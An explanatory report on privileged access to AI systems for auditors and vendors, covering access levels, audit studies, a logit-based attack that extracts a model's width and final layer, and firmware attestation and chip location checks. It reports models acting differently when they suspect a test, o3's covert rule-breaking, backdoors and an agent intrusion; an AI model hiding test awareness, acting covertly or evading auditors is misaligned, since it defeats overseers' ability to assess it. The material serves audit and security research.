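# Privileged Audit Access to AI Systems and the Security Risks of Access Held by Vendors

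## What privileged access means and who holds it

Privileged access to an AI system is any ability to read, change or enter it beyond what an ordinary user has. AI companies give some of this access to outside auditors who check their models for dangers. Suppliers and contractors hold more of it, because they often can't do their jobs without it. These auditors are about to become more common. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of that month to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

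Suppose a company asks such an auditor whether its new model is safe, but provides only a chat window. The auditor asks for help making a nerve agent and gets a refusal, but can't tell what caused it. The model may have learned during training to refuse. A separate filter may have caught the request before it reached the model, in which case anyone who gets around the filter may get an answer. Or the model may refuse only when a question looks like a test. More chatting would help the auditor a little in judging between these explanations, but wouldn't settle which is right.

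Some experimental evidence supports the worry. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an "auditing game", in which teams search a model for an objective that researchers have planted in it. A team with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, while a team that could only send questions did not. One game is thin evidence, and Goyal and colleagues found in their own experiments that deeper access mattered much more for some audit tasks than for others. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has also written that nobody should consider it to have "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude in its early work with those companies, because it lacked the access for a proper evaluation.

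### The layers of an AI system

A person who types a question into a chatbot interacts directly with only the top layer of a stack of software and hardware.

A user's message first reaches the application, which consists of the website or app, the user's account and history, any tools such as web search, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before the conversation. Someone with access to the application can read conversations and the system prompt. They can also rewrite the prompt or connect a new tool, which changes how the product behaves without changing the model itself.

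Safety filters are programs, usually smaller than the model, that check its inputs and outputs. Reading a filter's settings gives a good idea of which requests will get past it, and changing them can turn the protection off. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that even loosening a filter's threshold can materially change how easily people can misuse a system, though the underlying model stays the same.

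The model's weights are the numbers set by training, many billions of them in a large model. The computer combines them with the user's text to work out each piece of the answer. Weights are stored as files, so anyone who copies them and has the machines and skill to run them has the model. A thief also avoids the layers above, since stolen weights, as Brundage and colleagues note, run without the company's safeguards. Changing the weights changes the model's behaviour for everyone who uses that copy.

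The serving software loads the weights into memory, passes questions to the model and sends the answers back. It normally handles the questions and answers in readable form and can log them. A person who can alter this software can send some users' questions to a different model, or edit an answer after the model has produced it.

The operating system beneath it controls which programs run on each server and which files they may open. An administrator at this level can usually read the weights from the disk and install, stop or replace programs on the server.

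Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip or server. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), an announcement from the US standards agency, describes it as software that stays in the hardware's own memory when the power is off and that owners may rarely or never update. According to OpenPROT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of a firmware project's documentation, tampering with firmware can persist and can evade ordinary security measures because firmware operates below the operating system.

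This is why many suppliers sign their firmware. The supplier keeps a secret number, the signing key, and uses it to compute a signature from the contents of each new version. The device stores a matching public number and uses it to check the signature before accepting the update. If anyone alters the firmware, even slightly, the check fails. In practice nobody can work out the secret number from the public one, so whoever holds the signing key decides which firmware the device will accept as genuine.

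The chip, which does the arithmetic, is the lowest layer. Nobody can rewrite its circuits after manufacture, but people with physical access may attach equipment, change some of its settings, or infer secrets from its timing and power use.

Whoever controls a lower layer generally also controls the layers above it, though some processors have protected areas meant to prevent this.

A company runs many AI models and systems, so an auditor can assess its flagship chatbot accurately and still miss a riskier one. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish the model, which is the trained network, from the system a company creates by putting that model into a particular application. One model can be used in many systems with quite different risks. Brundage and colleagues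 add that developers also keep saved snapshots from training, research versions, customer versions, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

Much of what an auditor wants is outside the stack. Brundage and colleagues' list of possible sources includes training documentation, the company's own test results, records of computing use, board minutes, interviews with staff and attendance at meetings. Access to any of these also counts as privileged when the public doesn't have it.

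### What, how and for how long

Three questions pin down any particular case of access.

The first is what the holder can reach, and "access to the model" is too vague a description of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for instance, drew on the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, together with the models' raw reasoning text, which ordinary users don't usually see. That is much more access than a chat window gives, but much less than a copy of the weights would give. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also treats access to a model separately from information about it, such as how the company trained it or which safeguards surround it, and an evaluator can have plenty of one with almost none of the other.

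Access also differs in whether the holder can only read something or can change it too. Computer security makes finer distinctions. NIST's *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms* lists read, write, execute, append, modify, delete and create as examples of access types. "Execute" describes what a chat user does, which is to run the model without being able to read or rewrite it. Hurel and colleagues rate the power to change a model's internals as the riskiest access, since its holder could tamper with the model's behaviour directly. They call their ratings indicative and base them on workshops and consultations with 39 experts as well as published research. Read-only access to weights is also risky, because anyone who can read all of a file can usually copy it. An auditor who retrains a private copy of a model for a test and someone who can alter the copy that serves the public both have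 write access in some sense, but their positions are very different.

The remaining question is how long access lasts. Evaluators tend to worry that they get too little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they set out longer arrangements that run past 20 business days. Security specialists worry about access that stays active after the authorised period, where an adversary can exploit it. Hurel and colleagues call this "access persistence". A description of how long access lasts may therefore need to include both the end date in the contract and the date the login stops working.

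This definition of access is broader than the usual one. NIST's glossary defines a *privileged user* as someone authorised, and therefore trusted, to perform security functions that ordinary users may not. That works well for an administrator, but it fits poorly for an auditor who reads training records and performs no security function, and it leaves out anyone who can get in without permission. The broader definition depends on what a person is able to do, with or without permission. It also depends on what ordinary users can do, so reading a model's weights is no longer privileged once a company publishes them for anyone to download.

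### Who holds it

Company staff hold more privileged access than any other group. Some build the model and others run the servers, and few need access to everything. CSF Tools' *03.01.06*, which reproduces a NIST security rule, recommends limiting administrator accounts to specific people or roles and having those people use standard accounts for their everyday work.

Paid evaluators test models or check claims under a contract with the developer. This group will include the auditors that the six companies promised to hire. Independent researchers study a system on their own initiative and mostly have the same access as the public, though research programmes sometimes give them a little more. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments still rely on publicly available information and products.

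Incident investigators try to reconstruct what went wrong. Unlike evaluators, they want to know what a particular system did on a particular day, so they usually need logs. They don't necessarily get more access than evaluators do. Goyal and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved.

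Regulators and government testers can in principle rely on law to get access, but in the United States they mostly rely on consent, as everyone else does. In an executive order of June 2026, the government asked companies for early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the voluntary review period shrank from 90 days in a previous version to 30 in the final one. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as having testing agreements with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

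Contractors do work unrelated to auditing the company, such as labeling training data, maintaining software, or answering support tickets. Cloud suppliers own and run the computers that many AI companies rent, and chip suppliers write the firmware inside those computers. These people may not think of themselves as having access to an AI model, and a list of access holders written with only auditors in mind would omit them.

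One organisation can fill several of these roles. METR's *Updates*, a list of its work, includes tests of unreleased models, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, as well as funding to investigate incidents. Each of these jobs needs a different answer to the three questions, so someone who knows only that METR "has access" to a company knows very little about that access.

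### Vendor-held access

Vendor-held access is a supplier's or contractor's standing way into a system, such as a firmware-signing key, an emergency override account, or a contractor's login. It differs from audit access mainly in its purpose and in how long it is needed. A company grants audit access so that someone can check a claim, and the access is no longer needed once the check is over. A supplier keeps its access so that it can repair, update or operate a product, and that need lasts as long as the product does. Sometimes the company can't withdraw the supplier's access.

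Evaluators can be hard to distinguish from suppliers. Those who work for the same developers year after year hold their own credentials and have to guard them much as a supplier would. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes approved devices, a check on every request to a model, and limits on which models' transcripts each researcher may view. Applying the definitions to three cases can help clarify the distinction.

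Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture stayed off limits. This is clearly privileged access despite those exclusions. Reading documents and questioning staff doesn't require the power to change the model. The access isn't vendor-held, because its purpose is checking and it runs through machines Anthropic owns. This would change if METR kept a working account after the arrangement ended.

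NIST's definition misses the contractor whose login still works after the job ends. The contractor is no longer authorised, and may be honest and have forgotten the account exists, but can still use it, as can anyone who steals the password. What the account can reach and change depends on the old job, and nobody has decided how long the access should last. It counts as vendor-held access even though no one meant to create it. The remedy is to use temporary accounts that disable themselves, which Charnock and colleagues mention.

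A chip maker that alone can sign new firmware for the chips in an AI company's data centre has privileged access, even if it has no login, has never seen the model, and holds a signing key that opens no files. It can produce software that those chips will accept and that runs beneath every safeguard the AI company has installed. At first this gives it the power to change what the chips run but not to read any data, though malicious firmware might later expose what passes through the chip. The key isn't enough by itself, since somebody still has to get the new firmware onto the machines. But the power may last for the life of the hardware, and the AI company can't replace the public number if it is fixed in the chip. This definition is broad enough to make almost every hardware supplier a holder of privileged access. I think that is right, because ordinary computing already places that much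 trust in suppliers.

The access that makes an audit informative is often valuable to a thief. A model's weights may let an auditor find an objective that its answers conceal, but anyone who copies the weights has the model itself. An auditor can use a record of which dangerous requests get past the filters to judge how well they work, and an attacker could use the same record to beat them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says it will not publish some of its own safety work because the details could help malicious actors or are commercially sensitive. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on how risky a model is, which leads to disputes over what a report may contain.

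## Reading a model, from its answers to its weights

The terms for levels of access come from software testing, where a black box is a program that testers can run but not open. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) applied them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading systems could do little more than send questions and study the answers. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough, and later proposals have built on their categories.

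### What each level gives an auditor

Black-box access lets an auditor choose inputs, send them to the system and study the outputs. An auditor can run standard sets of test questions, or try to make the model misbehave, either by hand or with an automatic search. An auditor can also develop an attack on a model whose weights are public and then try it on the closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. But black-box testing can't show that a failure is absent, because there are too many possible inputs to try, and a model with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour) will look fine until somebody sends the trigger.

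Charnock and colleagues still call access black-box when it includes some things the public doesn't get, such as snapshots from training, the ability to switch off filters, and the raw reasoning a model writes before answering. Raw reasoning can help an evaluator tell a refusal from a real inability, but it doesn't reveal influences on the answer that the model never wrote down.

Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, most commonly token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a dangerous question with "yes". An auditor who can see the probability of "yes" needs to ask only once, while one who sees only the answers could ask 10,000 times and still have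 about a 37% chance of never getting a "yes". Longer answers are harder to assess this way because there are many ways to word the same thing. The auditor also learns only what the model is likely to say, not why.

Some grey-box arrangements also include activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes an input. White-box access covers all of the activations, plus the weights, the gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). A gradient measures how much a chosen output would change if each number that feeds into it changed slightly. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to break the model's safety training, while a black-box tester has to guess.

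White-box access also lets auditors look for evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only look for pandering in the model's answers, but white-box access makes it possible to train a probe, a small program that tries to read a particular fact from the activations, to tell liberal users from conservative ones. If no probe can do it, the model probably doesn't represent the difference and so can't pander to it. This is better evidence than a large set of answers that show no pandering, though the probe may have been a poor one.

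None of these tests requires the auditor to take a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever processes they like on the model through an interface but can't copy its parameters. In their comparison of techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the parameters. That matters a good deal for the dispute over security, if someone can build such an interface safely.

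Outside-the-box access covers the code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results that surround a model. Training data can show whether a model was trained on the questions in a test, which would make its score meaningless. Researchers who searched widely used training sets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. Internal test results can show whether a company knew of a problem before release. But records of how a company built a model don't establish how the finished model behaves.

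Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access by combining model access, information and time. Access Level 1 pairs black-box access with minimal information, Level 2 pairs grey-box access with substantial information, and Level 3 pairs white-box access with comprehensive information. Evaluators get at least 20 business days at Levels 1 and 2, and longer at Level 3. The levels are meant to define the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for but does not define. On their reading, Level 1 is the minimum under the code and Level 2 is the state of the art. In January 2026, they considered Level 2 clearly feasible for companies and wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

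The two schemes don't quite agree, so an auditor who reports "grey-box access" should also say what it included.

| What the auditor receives | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Black-box | Black-box |
| Raw reasoning text | Not listed | Black-box |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | White-box | Grey-box |
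| Gradients | White-box | White-box |
| A copy of the weights | White-box | Not listed |

### The argument for deeper access

The argument starts from the claim that some failures don't show up in sampled answers. Backdoors are enough to establish this, but other failures do show up. If a hiring model scores women lower than men, an auditor can see that in the scores. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act, and said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and backdoors are a clear counterexample.

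Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) centres on evaluation awareness, the possibility that a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it. This would be worse than an ordinary gap in testing, where more tests eventually help, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass any number of them.

Apollo Research notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated in writing, during evaluations, that they might be in a test. This alone doesn't show that the suspicion changed what they did. Apollo's joint project with OpenAI on the model o3 provides better evidence. Researchers edited o3's reasoning partway through and measured how often it went on to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being tested,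 and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Because the researchers made the change themselves, the result is good evidence that thoughts about testing affect behaviour, at least in o3 and in these scenarios. A tester who didn't account for this effect would have underestimated o3's rate of covert actions by nearly half.

The remaining claim is that internal signals can reveal test recognition when the written reasoning doesn't. For this, Apollo Research relies mainly on Anthropic's study of its own model Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, while tools that read its activations found signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. Another Anthropic tool, which translates activations into text, found such signs 16% of the time in cases where the model had written nothing of the kind. These figures are harder to interpret than the o3 result.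 Nobody has an independent record of what a model recognised, so some of the extra detections may be false alarms, and the tools may also have missed cases. Anthropic found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased when it suppressed the internal patterns linked to test recognition, which suggests that these patterns affect the model's behaviour.

Apollo Research therefore concludes that outside evaluators need, at a minimum, access to the model's raw reasoning and activations, to fine-tuning, and to versions of the model with fewer safety measures. It also recommends access to steering, which means adding to or suppressing patterns in the activations while the model runs, if the company uses steering in its own tests. More generally, it says outsiders should get every kind of access the company's internal testers relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This last demand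 is the easiest to defend, because if a company's safety claim depends on steering, nobody can check the claim without access to steering.

Apollo Research goes too far, though, when it says evaluators must assume that test recognition is always present and always materially affects black-box results. Rates of 6.5% and 16% don't support "always". Apollo is also an evaluator and would receive the access it recommends, which is a reason to examine its argument closely but not to reject it.

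Critics often object that methods for reading a model's internals are immature, and advocates of these methods partly agree. Casper and colleagues call them imperfect and say that scaling up a thorough analysis remains an open challenge. An auditor with full access to the activations but no reliable way to read them might produce a report that is more impressive but no more accurate. However, the objection doesn't apply to everything on Apollo's list, because auditors can fine-tune a model and edit its reasoning without understanding the activations.

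Others may prefer outside-the-box evidence to weights. Someone who wants to know whether a company trained its model on examples of deception could search billions of weights for traces of them or ask for the training records. The auditing game from the previous section doesn't show which is more useful, because the winning team had both the training data and the weights. Charnock and colleagues doubt that one can replace the other. They argue that even evaluators with the full dataset would find it very hard to detect a backdoor through black-box access. They also note that information is less useful to evaluators who have no time to read it, so a company could hand over a large number of documents a week before release and improve the audit very little.

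### What access, data and computing power buy

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access, compared with asking more questions or using a larger tool to analyse the answers. They simulated the auditor with a probe and varied how many of the model's layers it could use, how many queries it had, and how many parameters it contained, testing every combination on three audit tasks. They measured how well one family of probes did on particular models, and did not prove a theorem about how much access an audit needs.

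One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers to serve as the targets. Larger query samples reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is calculated from outputs, so an auditor who has enough of them has little reason to examine anything else.

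Another task was to catch a developer who cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they ranked a random dishonest case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that received only the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing power they had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. A cheating developer can easily swap one plausible answer for another, but it is harder to fake the internal numbers that should have produced that answer.

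The third task, detecting lies, used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Without any hidden layers, 3,000 transcripts gave a score of 0.90. With one hidden layer, 3,000 transcripts gave 0.98 and just 100 gave 0.92, so access to one layer helped more than having thirty times as much data. Most of the benefit therefore required far less than full white-box access. Results varied by model, however, and probes that used only the text scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, the only model where access to deeper layers kept raising the score.

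These results were for the kind of lies the probes were trained on, where a system prompt told the model to deceive. With the most data and full access, the average score was 0.99 on those lies and 0.67 on other types. For one type, in which a model picks a different answer under pressure, scores on Llama and Mistral fell to roughly chance, and deeper access made the probes slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes were fitted too closely to their training examples.

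This is a serious problem for the argument from internal signals. An auditor who worries that a new model is deceptive usually has no labelled examples of its deception to train a probe on, and the probes scored 0.67 under that condition. The results support giving auditors some access to activations, but they don't justify much confidence in a probe's output on an unfamiliar kind of lie.

The study may also understate what auditors can achieve, since better methods might do more with the same access. It doesn't test fine-tuning, steering or training records, and its simulated auditors couldn't choose their next question based on the last answer. Some of its charts, though, show the best of 64 runs, which a real auditor couldn't identify. Even so, the right amount of access probably depends on the question in real audits too, and a rule written with one model in mind may be wrong for the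 next.

### How scores give away a model's width

Token probabilities are among the mildest forms of grey-box access, but they can reveal part of a model's design because of how the model computes them. After processing a prompt, the model has a list of numbers called the hidden vector, whose length, *d*, is the model's width. In the last step, the model multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix of weights, *W*, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary.

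In a toy model with *d* = 2 and a vocabulary of four words, the hidden vector is (*a*, *b*), and *W* gives "yes" the score *a*, "no" the score *b*, "maybe" the score *a* + *b*, and "stop" the score 2*a* − *b*. Three prompts might produce the following.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | yes | no | maybe | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
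| C | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An outsider sees only the four scores in each row. Row C is twice row A minus row B, and any further prompt will also give some mixture of A and B, so the table of scores has rank 2 however many rows the outsider collects. If the width were 3, a third prompt would normally produce a row that is not a mixture of the first two. The outsider therefore learns that *d* = 2 without seeing a hidden vector or any part of *W*.

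The same reasoning works at full size. If *Q* is the table of scores and *H* the table of hidden vectors, then *Q* = *WH*, and the rank of *Q* can't exceed *d*. The rank equals *d* when *W* and *H* both have rank *d*. This requires at least *d* sufficiently varied prompts and a vocabulary of at least *d* tokens, and real vocabularies are much larger than *d*.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack on commercial models. Because of rounding errors, no row of real scores is an exact mixture of the others, so they measured how far the data spread in each independent direction and looked for a sudden drop. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

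Another obstacle was that companies didn't publish full lists of scores. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its "logit bias" setting let users raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues gave four tokens at a time a boost large enough to push them into the top five beside a reference token, then subtracted the boost. By repeating this, they could reconstruct the whole list.

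With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the width of its model ada (1,024) for about $1 and the entire final matrix for about $4. For babbage, the width (2,048) cost about $2 and the matrix about $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5, the widths cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that extracting the matrices would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't extract them. OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were correct.

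The attack recovered much less than the whole model. It recovered even the matrix only up to a change of coordinates. In the toy model, doubling the first column of *W* while halving *a* leaves every score unchanged, so an attacker can't tell the two versions apart, however many scores they collect. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that the layers beneath are far better hidden. In a toy network, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one lower matrix could change without altering any output. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the final layer, though the width does hint at a model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

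OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the probabilities it returned, a change one user dated to 3 March in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's forum. An attacker could still work out scores from logit bias alone, by finding how large a boost makes a token the model's top choice, but Carlini and colleagues estimated that having both logit bias and returned probabilities had made the attack ten times cheaper. Restrictions have since gone further. In 2025 Microsoft's documentation listed both features as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on its Azure cloud service. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* that the major models no longer support the queries used in the original attack.

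Removing a feature also deprives honest researchers with ordinary accounts of the measurement that makes rare answers visible. Adding noise to the scores might protect the model while leaving the feature in place. But if the noise is fresh each time, an attacker can repeat the prompt and average the noise out, which began to work at around 40 repetitions in experiments by Boyle and colleagues. When they rearranged the noise to keep the tokens in their original order, the noise itself revealed the model's width. Their own design, which withstood every attack they tried, uses a secret key to generate noise that differs between prompts but stays the same when a prompt is repeated.

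That is some reassurance, but evidence from live services would be better. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of the security of AI services and found that researchers had evaluated defences on commercial services at less than half the rate at which they had evaluated attacks.

### Reading a model and changing it

The strongest result in Apollo's case, the o3 experiment, came from editing the model's reasoning. A researcher who only read the reasoning could have noticed that o3 behaved better when it mentioned tests, but the scenarios that looked most like tests may also have been the least tempting. Editing only the reasoning rules out that explanation. Write access therefore lets an auditor test causes, while read access alone mostly shows correlations.

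An edit to a model's reasoning affects one answer, and steering lasts as long as someone applies it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which creates a new model that somebody has to store, guard and eventually delete. Auditors fine-tune mainly to find out what safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. If a few examples are enough to bring out a dangerous skill, the model very likely had it already. The result is less clear with a large set of examples, because the auditor may have taught the model the skill.

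Reading and writing also carry different risks. An auditor who reads too much may learn a secret, while one who fine-tunes the model may, without learning any secret, create a version that helps with things the original would have refused. OpenAI, for example, has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an interface, so they could change the model's behaviour without seeing its weights.

Anyone who can read all of a model's weights can usually copy them and fine-tune the copy. A contract that lets an auditor "inspect" the weights but forbids changing them therefore depends on the auditor being unable to take a copy away.

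For this reason, Charnock and colleagues' scheme is a little misleading in putting fine-tuning on an auditor's own data at the same level as viewing token probabilities. Both stop short of full white-box access, but only fine-tuning produces a new model. The scheme does separate fine-tuning on custom data, where the auditor chooses the examples, from fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. With a custom loss function, the auditor also decides what counts as a mistake and could, for instance, reward the model for concealing information to test whether a detector catches it.

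## Access through firmware and hardware

An AI company controls the software that writes its logs, so an auditor who reads the logs depends on the company's honesty. A report that the chip signs is harder to fake because the company doesn't have the chip's key, so several groups of researchers want to use firmware and hardware to check how companies and countries use AI chips. Others worry that the same features would give spies or saboteurs a way in. Much of the argument has been about Nvidia, which dominates the design of AI chips and denies that its products contain any hidden controls.

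### From a fixed key to a signed report

At the factory, the manufacturer puts the supplier's public key, or a short fingerprint of it, into a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite. The chip also has a small permanent program that runs first whenever the power comes on.

The supplier's signature on new firmware covers a hash of the file, a short number that depends on all of the file's contents. At start-up, in a process called secure boot, the permanent program recalculates the hash and uses the public key to check the signature. If the check succeeds, the firmware runs and can check the next piece of software in the same way. If it fails, the chip stops or loads a backup.

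A valid signature shows who approved the firmware, but not that the firmware is safe. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so many devices also store the lowest version number they will accept.

Secure boot protects the device, but an outsider needs attestation to check what software it has loaded. With attestation, the device records a hash of each piece of software before running it. In one common design, a protected register *R* starts at zero, and each new hash *m* updates it by the rule *R*(new) = *H*(*R*(old), *m*), where *H* is the hash function. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious program can't erase the record of its own loading. Anyone who knows the expected hashes can repeat the calculation and see that the register's value doesn't match.

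The device signs this record with a secret key that is unique to the chip and separate from the supplier's signing key. A certificate from the supplier confirms that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. The outsider also sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the chip includes in the report so that the company cannot resend an old report.

Nvidia sells chips that produce signed measurements. Its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, collects them through a program on the customer's server. According to Nvidia, a verification service then compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. It works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper chips, such as the H100.

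Anyone who accepts that "pass" is relying on Nvidia to certify the chip, supply the reference values and make the comparison. That reliance is reasonable when guarding against a dishonest customer, but it gives little protection against Nvidia itself.

### What an inspector could learn

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what reports from hardware might eventually cover, including how much computing a developer did, how the chips were connected, where they are, and possibly the data and training methods.

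Identifying the software is the most familiar of these tasks. A hash identifies a file, but an inspector needs the source code to find out what the file does. Nvidia's current checks cover only the chip's firmware and settings. To cover the customer's training program, the chain of measurements would have to extend to that program, which is one use of trusted execution environments.

Some rules depend on the amount of computing used. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they would take about 145 days to reach that threshold. An inspector with trustworthy counts from every chip could add them up, but would also have to know which chips worked together, because the total can be the same whether the chips train one model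 or run a hundred unrelated jobs. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat the connections between chips as a separate thing to verify.

An inspector can't tell from these figures what a model learned to do. The same program, running on the same chips for the same number of days, can produce a medical assistant or a model with a hidden objective, depending on the training data. A signed hash of the data would let an inspector confirm that a particular dataset was used, but somebody would still have to read the dataset and test the finished model.

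Inspectors can also miss chips that never report. If a company declares 20,000 chips and hides 5,000, the reports from the declared chips may all be accurate. Inspectors would need sales records or a register of chips to notice that some were missing. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that investing in verification now could reduce the cost and security concerns of later agreements between states. Such agreements could also use separate monitoring devices and human inspectors, which would help with hidden chips.

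### Reports, memory and new firmware

In debates, "access to the chip" may mean the power to receive signed reports, read the machine's memory, or install new firmware, and these powers carry very different risks.

A government inspector can check whether a chip is running approved firmware by sending it a nonce. The chip returns signed measurements, and the inspector verifies the signature with a public key and compares the measurements with a list of expected hashes. The inspector never sees the chip's memory, which holds the model's weights and users' conversations, and nobody can recover the weights from a hash. The inspector also has no signing key, so a thief who stole everything on the inspector's computer would learn which firmware the chips run but couldn't change it.

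Reading memory is much more dangerous, because it lets someone copy the model. Someone who can install firmware could add code that reads the memory or makes the chip calculate wrongly.

Fleet Intelligence is a working example of the first power without the other two. Its agent collects data about the machines, and Nvidia says the software can't modify the chips' configuration or operations. But Nvidia holds the key that signs its firmware, so a customer who accepts that the agent is harmless still has to trust Nvidia's updates. Adding a new kind of report to chips already in use may require a firmware update, in which case the supplier would use the third power once and the inspector would never need it.

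### What exists and what is still on paper

| Mechanism | What it would do | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware attestation | Report whether a chip is genuine and runs the expected firmware | In commercial use |
| Delay-based location check | Estimate where a chip is | Prototype on the H100; Nvidia now requires location software from some foreign cloud companies |
| Reports on computing and connections | Support or refute claims about a training run | Research proposals that could use some existing features |
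| Off-switch in firmware | Stop a chip that lacks a current licence | Proposal using existing security hardware |
| Off-switch in silicon | Do the same with thousands of separate circuits | Design on paper |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Enforce rules that can change after sale | Design on paper |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a signal. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia, and a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur sends it a signal. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 kilometres. A chip in Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometres away, would take at least 40 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up to make the chip seem closer.

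The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median error of about 60 miles for location estimates and says that a small team built a prototype on the H100 in a few weeks, using ordinary software. The think tank considers that margin precise enough to identify a chip's country with near-perfect accuracy. That is probably right for most data centres, but half of the estimates are off by more than about 60 miles, and the country would be harder to determine for a site near a border. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

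Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that smuggling typically happens in transit, often through shell companies that relabel the chips and send them on. A chip can't respond to a timing check while it is in a crate, so the check could detect smuggling only later, when the chip failed to respond from its declared site. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests using timing as a first check and following up anomalies with video or on-site inspections.

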